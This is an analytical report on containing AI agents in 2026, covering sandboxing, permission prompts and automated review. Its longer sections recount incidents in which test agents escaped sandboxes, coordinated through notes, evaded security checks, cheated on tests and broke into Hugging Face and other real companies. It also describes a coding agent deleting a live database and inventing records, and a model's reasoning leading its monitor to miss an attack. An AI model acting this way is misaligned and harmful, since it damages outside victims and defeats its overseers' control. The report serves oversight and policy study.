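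Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has stronger protection than the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that office workers can't be expected to judge a programmer's commands, so the limits have to work without their help. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine that can see little besides the folder the user selects. At first the whole agent ran inside it, which made Cowork unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the part that handles the conversation with the user outside. Customers' security teams also complained that their monitoring software couldn't see into the virtual machine.

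In 2026 it became easier both to confine Copilot and to run it unsupervised. GitHub (2026) included a local sandbox in the standard Copilot subscription in June, and administrators can enforce it across a company. In JetBrains' editors, though, the sandbox settings appear only if the user's organisation has enabled or configured them, according to GitHub's September notes. That spring, GitHub had introduced Autopilot, a mode in which the agent approves its own actions and keeps going until the task is done. Techzine reported in June that a new version of Microsoft's editor enabled Autopilot by default, although users still choose which level of permission their sessions start with.

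### What containment costs

The main drawback of containment is that it interrupts the agent's work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Each of the other 720 would stop the agent until somebody answered an approval request, often for something as routine as fetching a web page.

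Some users respond by turning off the sandbox. Others write standing permissions so broad that they cover almost any command, or approve requests they don't understand. Trębacz and colleagues mention one settings file that, in effect, always let Codex start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

But a sandbox can also save time. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. When Anthropic added a sandbox, these requests fell by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. This makes containment unusual, since most security measures slow people down.

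Sandboxing takes work before it saves any time, however. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Turning off the permission prompts takes a few seconds. A developer with a deadline this afternoon will probably compare how long the two options take to set up, not the interruptions over the next year.

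### Approvals that nobody reads

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approved some commands automatically, and many of those rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

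Most of the requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they evidently pay attention when there is something to decide. To test this more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

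The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was about to replace most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, real developers would have to be several times as careful as these testers for the prompts to be much of a safeguard.

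Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August and stopped charging those users for the extra computing. In late October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. OpenAI's version remains optional. In the Codex illustration, OpenAI's check would review the 720 requests, refuse seven and stop for a person three times.

These systems do well in tests, but they still make mistakes. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, found that prompt injections succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's limits off, and about 6% with automated review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's check on. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer missed about a tenth of the cases in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task. Trębacz and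 colleagues don't expect this kind of system to ever offer firm guarantees.

How much a mistake matters depends on what else limits the agent. Codex's reviewer handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so most of the agent's work stays confined even if the reviewer approves requests it shouldn't. Claude Code's check can run without a sandbox, and Anthropic describes it as a way to compensate where limits on the agent's environment aren't available. The check is clearly better than a tired person clicking "yes", but it isn't containment, because it works only if a model judges correctly.

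### How many companies isolate their agents

VentureBeat surveyed 107 companies with more than 100 employees. About half monitored what their agents did, and about half enforced limited permissions, but only 30% put their highest-risk agents in sandboxes. Among companies with more than 1,000 employees, 20% did, even though those companies reported more incidents and near misses. In 69% of companies, at least some agents shared credentials. *Agentic security*, another VentureBeat report, gives a lower figure for isolation, less than a fifth. Respondents to the June survey were few and self-selected, so the difference may not be a decline.

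Other surveys have found similar results. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 33% of 202 large organisations gave agents only the access they needed. Cequence, which sells security products, helped publish that survey.

The surveys differ more on how often things go wrong. In VentureBeat's survey, 18% of companies reported a confirmed incident and another 36% a near miss. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 47% had had an incident in the past year. The surveys probably define "incident" differently, and a company that watches its agents closely will also find more to report.

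Companies do care about security. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey in which 67.8% of respondents had delayed or stopped deploying an agent after a security or governance review. But a review before launch only decides whether to use the agent. It doesn't limit what the agent can reach six months later, after somebody has connected it to four more systems.

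Personal use may be even less contained, because people at home have no security department to delay deployment. Hayum and colleagues describe OpenClaw, free software that became popular in January and lets an agent act continually on its owner's behalf. They say such agents are often "insecure, misusable, and unreliable", yet OpenClaw became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever.

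The condition that a remedy be available with tolerable effort and expense is partly met. A coding agent that works on a copy of a project can be sandboxed today with almost no effort or expense, and Codex and Zed provide a sandbox by default. An agent that has to read email, issue refunds or repair a live database is harder to contain because it needs access to the things a sandbox would protect, so its owner has to rely more on narrow credentials. Nobody knows how to secure such systems completely, as security engineer Eric Rescorla notes in a July draft (ekr 2026), but the 2008 repair to the internet's naming system was also incomplete and still well worth installing.

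### Replit and Kiro

Two accidents show who bears the losses when containment is missing. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to The Stack, the agent deleted a live database during a freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and made up user records. Lemkin restored the data within a couple of hours.

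Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised, called the deletion "unacceptable", and wrote that Replit had started automatically separating test databases from live ones. This separation was a real containment measure, whereas the freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it. Lemkin bore the direct loss, but he had been describing the experiment to a large audience, so Replit's reputation suffered too. Replit might have made the same change more slowly for a customer with no audience.

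The second accident happened at Amazon in December 2025. An engineer let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, work on a service that shows cloud customers what they are spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report that Kiro deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on, taking the service down for 13 hours in part of China. The newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to approve their changes.

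Amazon called this inaccurate. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud services. Amazon told Reuters it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to The Decoder. A spokesperson said Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes the setting, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

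The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because if an agent has access it should not have, containment has failed, whoever granted the access. Amazon evidently agreed, because it then required a colleague's review for access to live systems. But the emphasis on user error matters for other Kiro users because, like blaming a careless employee, it does not address the product's own settings.

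The engineer was also under some pressure to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their progress. Amazon doesn't seem to have had a comparable target for narrow permissions.

### Who pays for a larger accident

Amazon was unusual in that it made the agent, ran it and owned the service that failed. Usually different companies do these things, and a contract divides the loss between them. In their standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic have not promised that the service will be free of errors, and they have generally capped what a customer can recover at about a year's fees. If a company paid $40,000 a year for coding agents and one of them destroyed data worth $3 million, the supplier would owe at most about $40,000. A large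 customer might negotiate better terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard ones.

The company might then turn to its insurer. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves more of the loss with the company that runs the agent, which ought to make the company more careful if it knows about the exclusion.

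Insurance written specifically for AI agents could do more. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, audits agents against a security standard it developed and insures those that meet it. If companies with good sandboxes and narrow credentials paid lower premiums, containment would save them money even in years without an accident. But insurers normally base such discounts on a long record of claims, and agents are too new to have one.

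Neither contracts nor insurance do much for outsiders, such as patients whose records a clinic's agent leaks. They may recover nothing unless they sue.

The condition that losses fall on those who can prevent them is partly met for everyday accidents. A company that runs an agent loses its own data and can prevent this by limiting the agent's access. Someone whose agent deletes their photographs could also have limited its access, but may not know how. The developer chooses the defaults that most people keep, but loses mainly reputation and some future sales. The condition is not met for a disaster, because most of the loss would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

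### Getting used to it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite known problems with the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Hot gas had first damaged a seal in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any damage, but engineers investigated, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and came to treat that amount of damage as normal. When later flights came back with more damage, they did the same. On the unusually cold morning of the Challenger launch, a seal failed completely and seven people died.

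In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed the rules, but that what they considered acceptable had shifted through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in December 2025, in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models are unreliable, so a careful designer would check their output before acting on it. Rehberger argues that companies skip the check because skipping it "worked last time", and that each temporary shortcut becomes the new standard. AI companies also encourage users to install agents while warning that the agents might compromise their computers.

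Some of Anthropic's figures fit this description well. The share of users with standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and the testers became less careful as the session went on without trouble. Anthropic also says that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, an idea it would have rejected "out of hand" a year earlier.

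That last example could also be a sensible response to better models and better safeguards, which is how Anthropic explains it. Giving a new employee more responsibility after a good first year isn't deviance. Relaxing the standard is justified when the agent has passed a test that could have shown it to be unsafe. A year without a disaster is a poor reason if the risk is rare, since the year would probably have been uneventful anyway. The comparison with Challenger is also a little unfair to the users, because NASA's engineers had damaged seals to examine after a flight, whereas someone who has approved 200 harmless commands has seen no sign of trouble.

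Rehberger's essay touched on an older worry of Simon Willison's. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection "in the absence of any headline-grabbing examples" of real economic harm.

VentureBeat's survey suggests that companies respond to harm even when it doesn't make headlines. Among those that had had an incident or a near miss, 42.1% planned to buy or replace security tools for their agents within 90 days, compared with 14.0% of those with no incident. Among those with a confirmed incident, the figure was 52.6%. The gap may exist partly because companies that use more agents have more accidents and also buy more tools. But the new tools may not provide containment or address what went wrong. Among companies that shared credentials between agents and had already had an incident, only about one in ten was considering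 a product to give each agent its own identity.

### Safer defaults and the NIST request

Several containment improvements have come without a widely reported loss. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code after noticing that users lost interest in the permission prompts within weeks of the launch, and Claude Cowork included a virtual machine from the first version. Commercial interest helped, because customers want an agent they can leave alone for hours, and a sandbox makes that safer. But they can also do that by turning the prompts off, so commercial interest doesn't reliably favour containment.

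Government standards have developed more slowly. On 8 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Hayum and colleagues wrote their recommendations in reply. In May NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

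A summary of opinions doesn't itself change what companies do, and NIST's guidance is usually voluntary for private companies. The most promising finding is that respondents widely saw security concerns as a barrier to using agents. If customers are holding back for that reason, a developer can win business by containing its agents well, much as Microsoft had to improve its web server when buyers threatened to leave. But OpenClaw's popularity is evidence that many users are not holding back.

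A standard might work best if aimed at the developers. In VentureBeat's survey, 82% of companies said their main protection for agents came from their AI or cloud provider, and hardly any used a specialist security product. If a handful of providers turned on stronger limits by default, most of these companies would get them without deciding anything.

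## The containment failures of 2026 and what the laboratories changed

The AI providers had their own reasons to tighten containment in 2026, because several of the year's worst failures happened while they were training or testing their models. These failures test two of the five conditions. If the providers accepted the failures as proof, and if a few companies can act without waiting for everyone else, containment inside the laboratories should have improved within months.

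### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agent works in a sandbox, and OpenAI turns off many of the safeguards its customers get, because it wants to know what the model could do without them. In July, agents taking this test got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers. They combined previously unknown flaws in both companies' systems with passwords and keys exposed on the public internet.

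The problems had started two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents in an internal service they shared | No response on record |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw signs of this in late May |
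| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use put the service out of action | Staff opened a security incident, withdrew credentials, closed the known weakness and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Some reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
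| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
| 16–17 July | They were by now attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
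| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and admitted its part publicly |

In its first call to Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the victim about an attack by OpenAI's own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that call to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Tom's Hardware reports that two Anthropic models refused to help Hugging Face read its logs of the attack because they were full of real attack commands, so the company used a Chinese model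 that anyone can download.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

An agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it wrote the first note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The note looked harmless, and understandably nobody raised an alarm. Two weeks later, agents were using the internet without permission, and a team inside OpenAI saw some of this. But when the shared service failed in July, the leaders handling the failure did not know about the notes, or at least did not know what they meant.

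The response to the 27 June alert is harder to excuse. Staff correctly traced the alert to the hacking test, found that the agents were using the service to pass messages and move through the network, and let the test continue. Perhaps they were not alarmed because they expected hacking in such a test, which would be a case of the drift that Vaughan described at NASA. After the outage, OpenAI repaired the service, fixing the weakness the agents had used, and restarted the tests within two days. But the agents were still looking for a way out, and they found another one the next day.

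OpenAI also had a monitoring system that might have caught them. It uses AI to read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. Before July this system covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI says the version it was running in August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

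That may well be true, but the claim describes the system after OpenAI had revised and expanded it, not the one it had in July. Paging someone earlier would have helped only if that person had stopped the test. On 27 June, people received an alert but did not stop it.

ExploitGym itself made the incident worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. Many had already found the answer by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face for days on the assumption that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

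Training may have encouraged this persistence, since OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around tools that didn't work. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI let investigate, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Some agents read the notes and refused to join in, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical", but it took only a few willing agents to break in.

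When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. This is good news for customers, but it also gives them a reason to see what happened as a laboratory accident.

### Test environments left connected to the internet

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth case that the first search had missed. It dated from January, so the company had gone about seven months without knowing of it. A second search, covering about 481 million transcripts, turned up nothing worse.

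OpenAI's agents broke through flawed isolation, whereas Anthropic's agents were never isolated from the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left it connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. Fixing the flaws in OpenAI's isolation takes months of engineering, while somebody could presumably have found Anthropic's problem by trying to open a web page from inside the test.

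Two of the incidents caused clear damage. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company but attacked a real one with a similar name, downloading its users' data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in the public package repository that most Python programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third incident, a research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it had identified them as real.

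Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers went back to points in the Mythos 5 transcript, made it clearer that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The model mostly carried on attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

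This matters for containment because some monitors also rely on what a model writes. Anthropic tried its new monitors of that kind on the three July cases, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that nothing was real, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this sort of behaviour reliably, though the miss is still a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

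The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Without isolation, the institute was relying on the model to behave.

Meta and Google also confirmed cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems. In little more than two months, four leading developers had disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems. All four are unlikely to have developed the problem that summer, so some of them probably had not looked very hard for it before.

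Anthropic kept looking and found smaller cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that was meant to require payment or a pass, and getting around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune and The Business Times reported one July case in which Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked the tip as spam, but called the two months Anthropic took to find and report the incident "unacceptable".

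These cases came from ordinary work as well as from tests, and most did not involve hacking. Anthropic calls them much less severe than the earlier ones, which seems right. They are also closer to what a customer's agent might do in everyday use when it treats a restriction as an obstacle.

### How serious the harm was

None of these events was a disaster. Nobody died, no essential service stopped, and no estimate of the losses comes near $1 billion. The summer's failures also fall well below OpenAI's threshold for a "systemic" risk, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

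The break-in at Hugging Face was more than a near miss. Outsiders' software controlled company servers, took private code, and copied some private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face then had to investigate and clean up. The break-in belongs at the low end of the costly incidents, although no cost figure is public. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts, but SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* noted at the time that this finding rested on the company's own investigation. The Anthropic case with the deleted records also belongs among the costly incidents. The October cases were near misses.

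The harm was small because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, but the incident was a warning. An attacker with the same access who wanted to do damage could have tried to plant malicious code in some of the AI models that many companies download from Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew of the break-in. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of its research sandboxes off from outside networks. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model responsible. It then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

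On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next major model, and slowed its development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, so this part of OpenAI's response had a separate cause. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, written before the summer, requires stronger safeguards during development for a model at that level. The slowdown was closer to early reform than anything else OpenAI did, because a measurement triggered it. But it was brief, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

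The changes to monitoring look more durable. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, uses tools in training or testing. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

OpenAI also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop the test. In August a person still had to order the pause, although CyberScoop described it as automatic. OpenAI hoped to build automatic shutdown.

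#### The second escape

On 20 September a research model at OpenAI reached the internet from a restricted training environment. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. By September OpenAI had an automatic shutdown, but it failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training for a second time, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

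This is the best evidence available on whether the summer's reforms worked, and it is mixed. OpenAI noticed that its agents were on the internet after a quarter of an hour in September, compared with 11 days in July. But if staff had applied the August rule to this alert, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes, and it continued for 2 hours and 45 minutes. The isolation also failed again, although OpenAI had made strengthening it a priority for the previous two months.

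Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, in environments with no internet connection. OpenAI announced the change on 23 October. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) connects it to the series of incidents. Blocking internet access is simpler than the containment the company had tried before and leaves much less room for error.

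OpenAI's new training environment can still fail. Before relying on it, OpenAI had its strongest models attack it. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, under headings that include escaping hardened virtual machines and finding new paths to the internet. It was better for OpenAI to learn of these weaknesses in a test, but the next model will be better at finding such paths.

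OpenAI has also changed how it shuts down research models. In November it described a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the order, and monitoring that automatically halts the work if a model reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). There is no public evidence of how either has performed in a real emergency.

#### The shelved model

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

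OpenAI gave up a product by this decision, which is better evidence of seriousness than a statement would be, but it is only one decision about one model. OpenAI seems to have kept the standard after the first delay it caused. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and by OpenAI's account it took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra had.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic hardened its test environments, added monitors that can block an action in progress, and set conditions that outside partners must meet before they test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The conditions for partners address the cause of Anthropic's incidents most directly.

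In October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. By early December, there was no sign that it had restored access. Many customers want agents that use the web, and tests without it will show less about how those agents behave, so Anthropic will probably have to bring some access back. How it does so will be a better test of the reform than the suspension.

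The company also promised to publish what it learns about its models' behaviour more regularly. The October report, part of that effort, is a reasonable start. It came out a month after the September one and contained embarrassing news that no outsider seems to have demanded.

### Outside assessors

Both companies have given outside evaluators access. Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement with METR to investigate the four test incidents. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI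 can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Embedded assessors could have made a difference in June. A METR employee who saw the alert of 27 June would have had no deadline for the test and no reason to consider hacking normal. But that person might not have been able to do anything about it. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and their main power is to publish. Publishing can have a considerable effect, as the Cyber Safety Review Board's third report did on Microsoft, but the board ended when somebody with authority over it wanted to save money.

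### Which changes bind anyone

| Change | What keeps it in place | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI's own decision | Both over, after two weeks and 11 days |
| OpenAI's required monitoring | A company rule and a large share of computing | Still in use; it worked on 20 September |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A company rule that staff have to follow | The September run went on far longer; faster shutdown since |
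| OpenAI's offline training | The design of the network, and a company rule | In use since 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A single decision | A successor came out in November |
| Anthropic's suspension of live internet access | Anthropic's own decision | No sign of a reversal |
| Outside assessors | Contracts with each company | Less than two months old |

Under the definition of reform used here, the pauses and the shelved model don't count, because each was a one-time decision. The monitoring and the offline training probably do, since they are now part of how OpenAI trains its models and someone would have to deliberately remove them. The assessors may count as reform in a year.

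No outside authority appears to have ordered these changes, and the companies can undo them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. In September OpenAI wrote that safety documentation "should be required" before any major training run continues. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the full version, a structured argument like those used in aviation, as an "aspirational north star".

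### Whether the proof persuaded anyone

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the company's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His criticism had some merit, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington a week later to push for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

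The complaint is weaker now than it was in July. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that other AI executives had pressed OpenAI to explain itself, and five weeks after its admission the company published a long and unflattering account. The account included the alert of 27 June, which a company interested only in publicity would probably have left out. Five years after the SolarWinds attack, there was still no comparable public inquiry into it.

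The developers accepted the proof, but they already had much of it. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and Anthropic had the transcript of a real break-in from January. In *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, digitalspirits argues that little about the July incident was new and asks why it had such an effect. A plausible answer is that the victim was another company, which announced the incident. OpenAI could treat an outage of its own service as a repair job, but not an incident on Hugging Face's servers. Similarly, Anthropic searched its records only after reading about OpenAI's incident.

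If that is right, whether people accept proof depends partly on who holds it and what they think it shows. Evidence that stays inside one company may not persuade anyone, even that company. The reforms so far mostly concern the developers' own training and testing, and customers could conclude from OpenAI's finding about ChatGPT's safeguards that their own agents are a separate case. Anthropic's October report suggests that they are not entirely separate.

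Containment largely met the condition that only a few actors need to act. OpenAI could take its training offline without asking Google, much as Microsoft had stopped work on Windows without asking anyone. The laboratories moved much faster than the networks that took eighteen years to adopt signed routes. The number of actors is slightly larger than it looks, though, because testing partners also matter, and one partner's mistake caused Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI also expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. The developers of those other models have taken no part in these reforms.

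The condition fails for anything that slows a company down. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult. On 1 December *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised the company's proposal for common rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards work before it goes beyond an agreed level of capability. The proposal does not specify that level or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

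That is close to what the critics had been saying since July. In an article about renewed calls for regulation, Common Dreams quoted the researcher Theo Bearman, who called the break-in a "quintessential warning shot". The critics argue that voluntary steps last only as long as the companies can afford them. The record since July doesn't prove this, because the most costly steps that remain, monitoring and offline training, have survived for two to four months in a very competitive market. But OpenAI has now explained why they might not survive much longer, and it knows more about the competition than its critics do.

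## What governments did after the 2026 failures

OpenAI complained that a cautious laboratory can lose ground to its rivals, which is an argument for the fifth condition, that someone has the power to require the remedy. The TSA had that power over pipelines in 2021, but in July 2026 no American agency seems to have had comparable power over AI companies. The federal government had a voluntary arrangement for testing new models, California had a law on reporting incidents, and the European Union had a broader law that its regulator could not enforce until August.

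### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how well they can hack. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

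*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called this a fundamental change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. So a demonstration of what a model could do had some effect in Washington before the public knew of any serious escape.

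The order was little use in July. It concerns models nearly ready for release, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. It does not require anyone to report incidents, and one clause bars using its section on models to authorize mandatory licensing. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but OpenAI had not meant to break into anything.

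### State reporting laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of the largest models must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it believes there is an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). The law also makes large developers publish safety frameworks, and each violation of a framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

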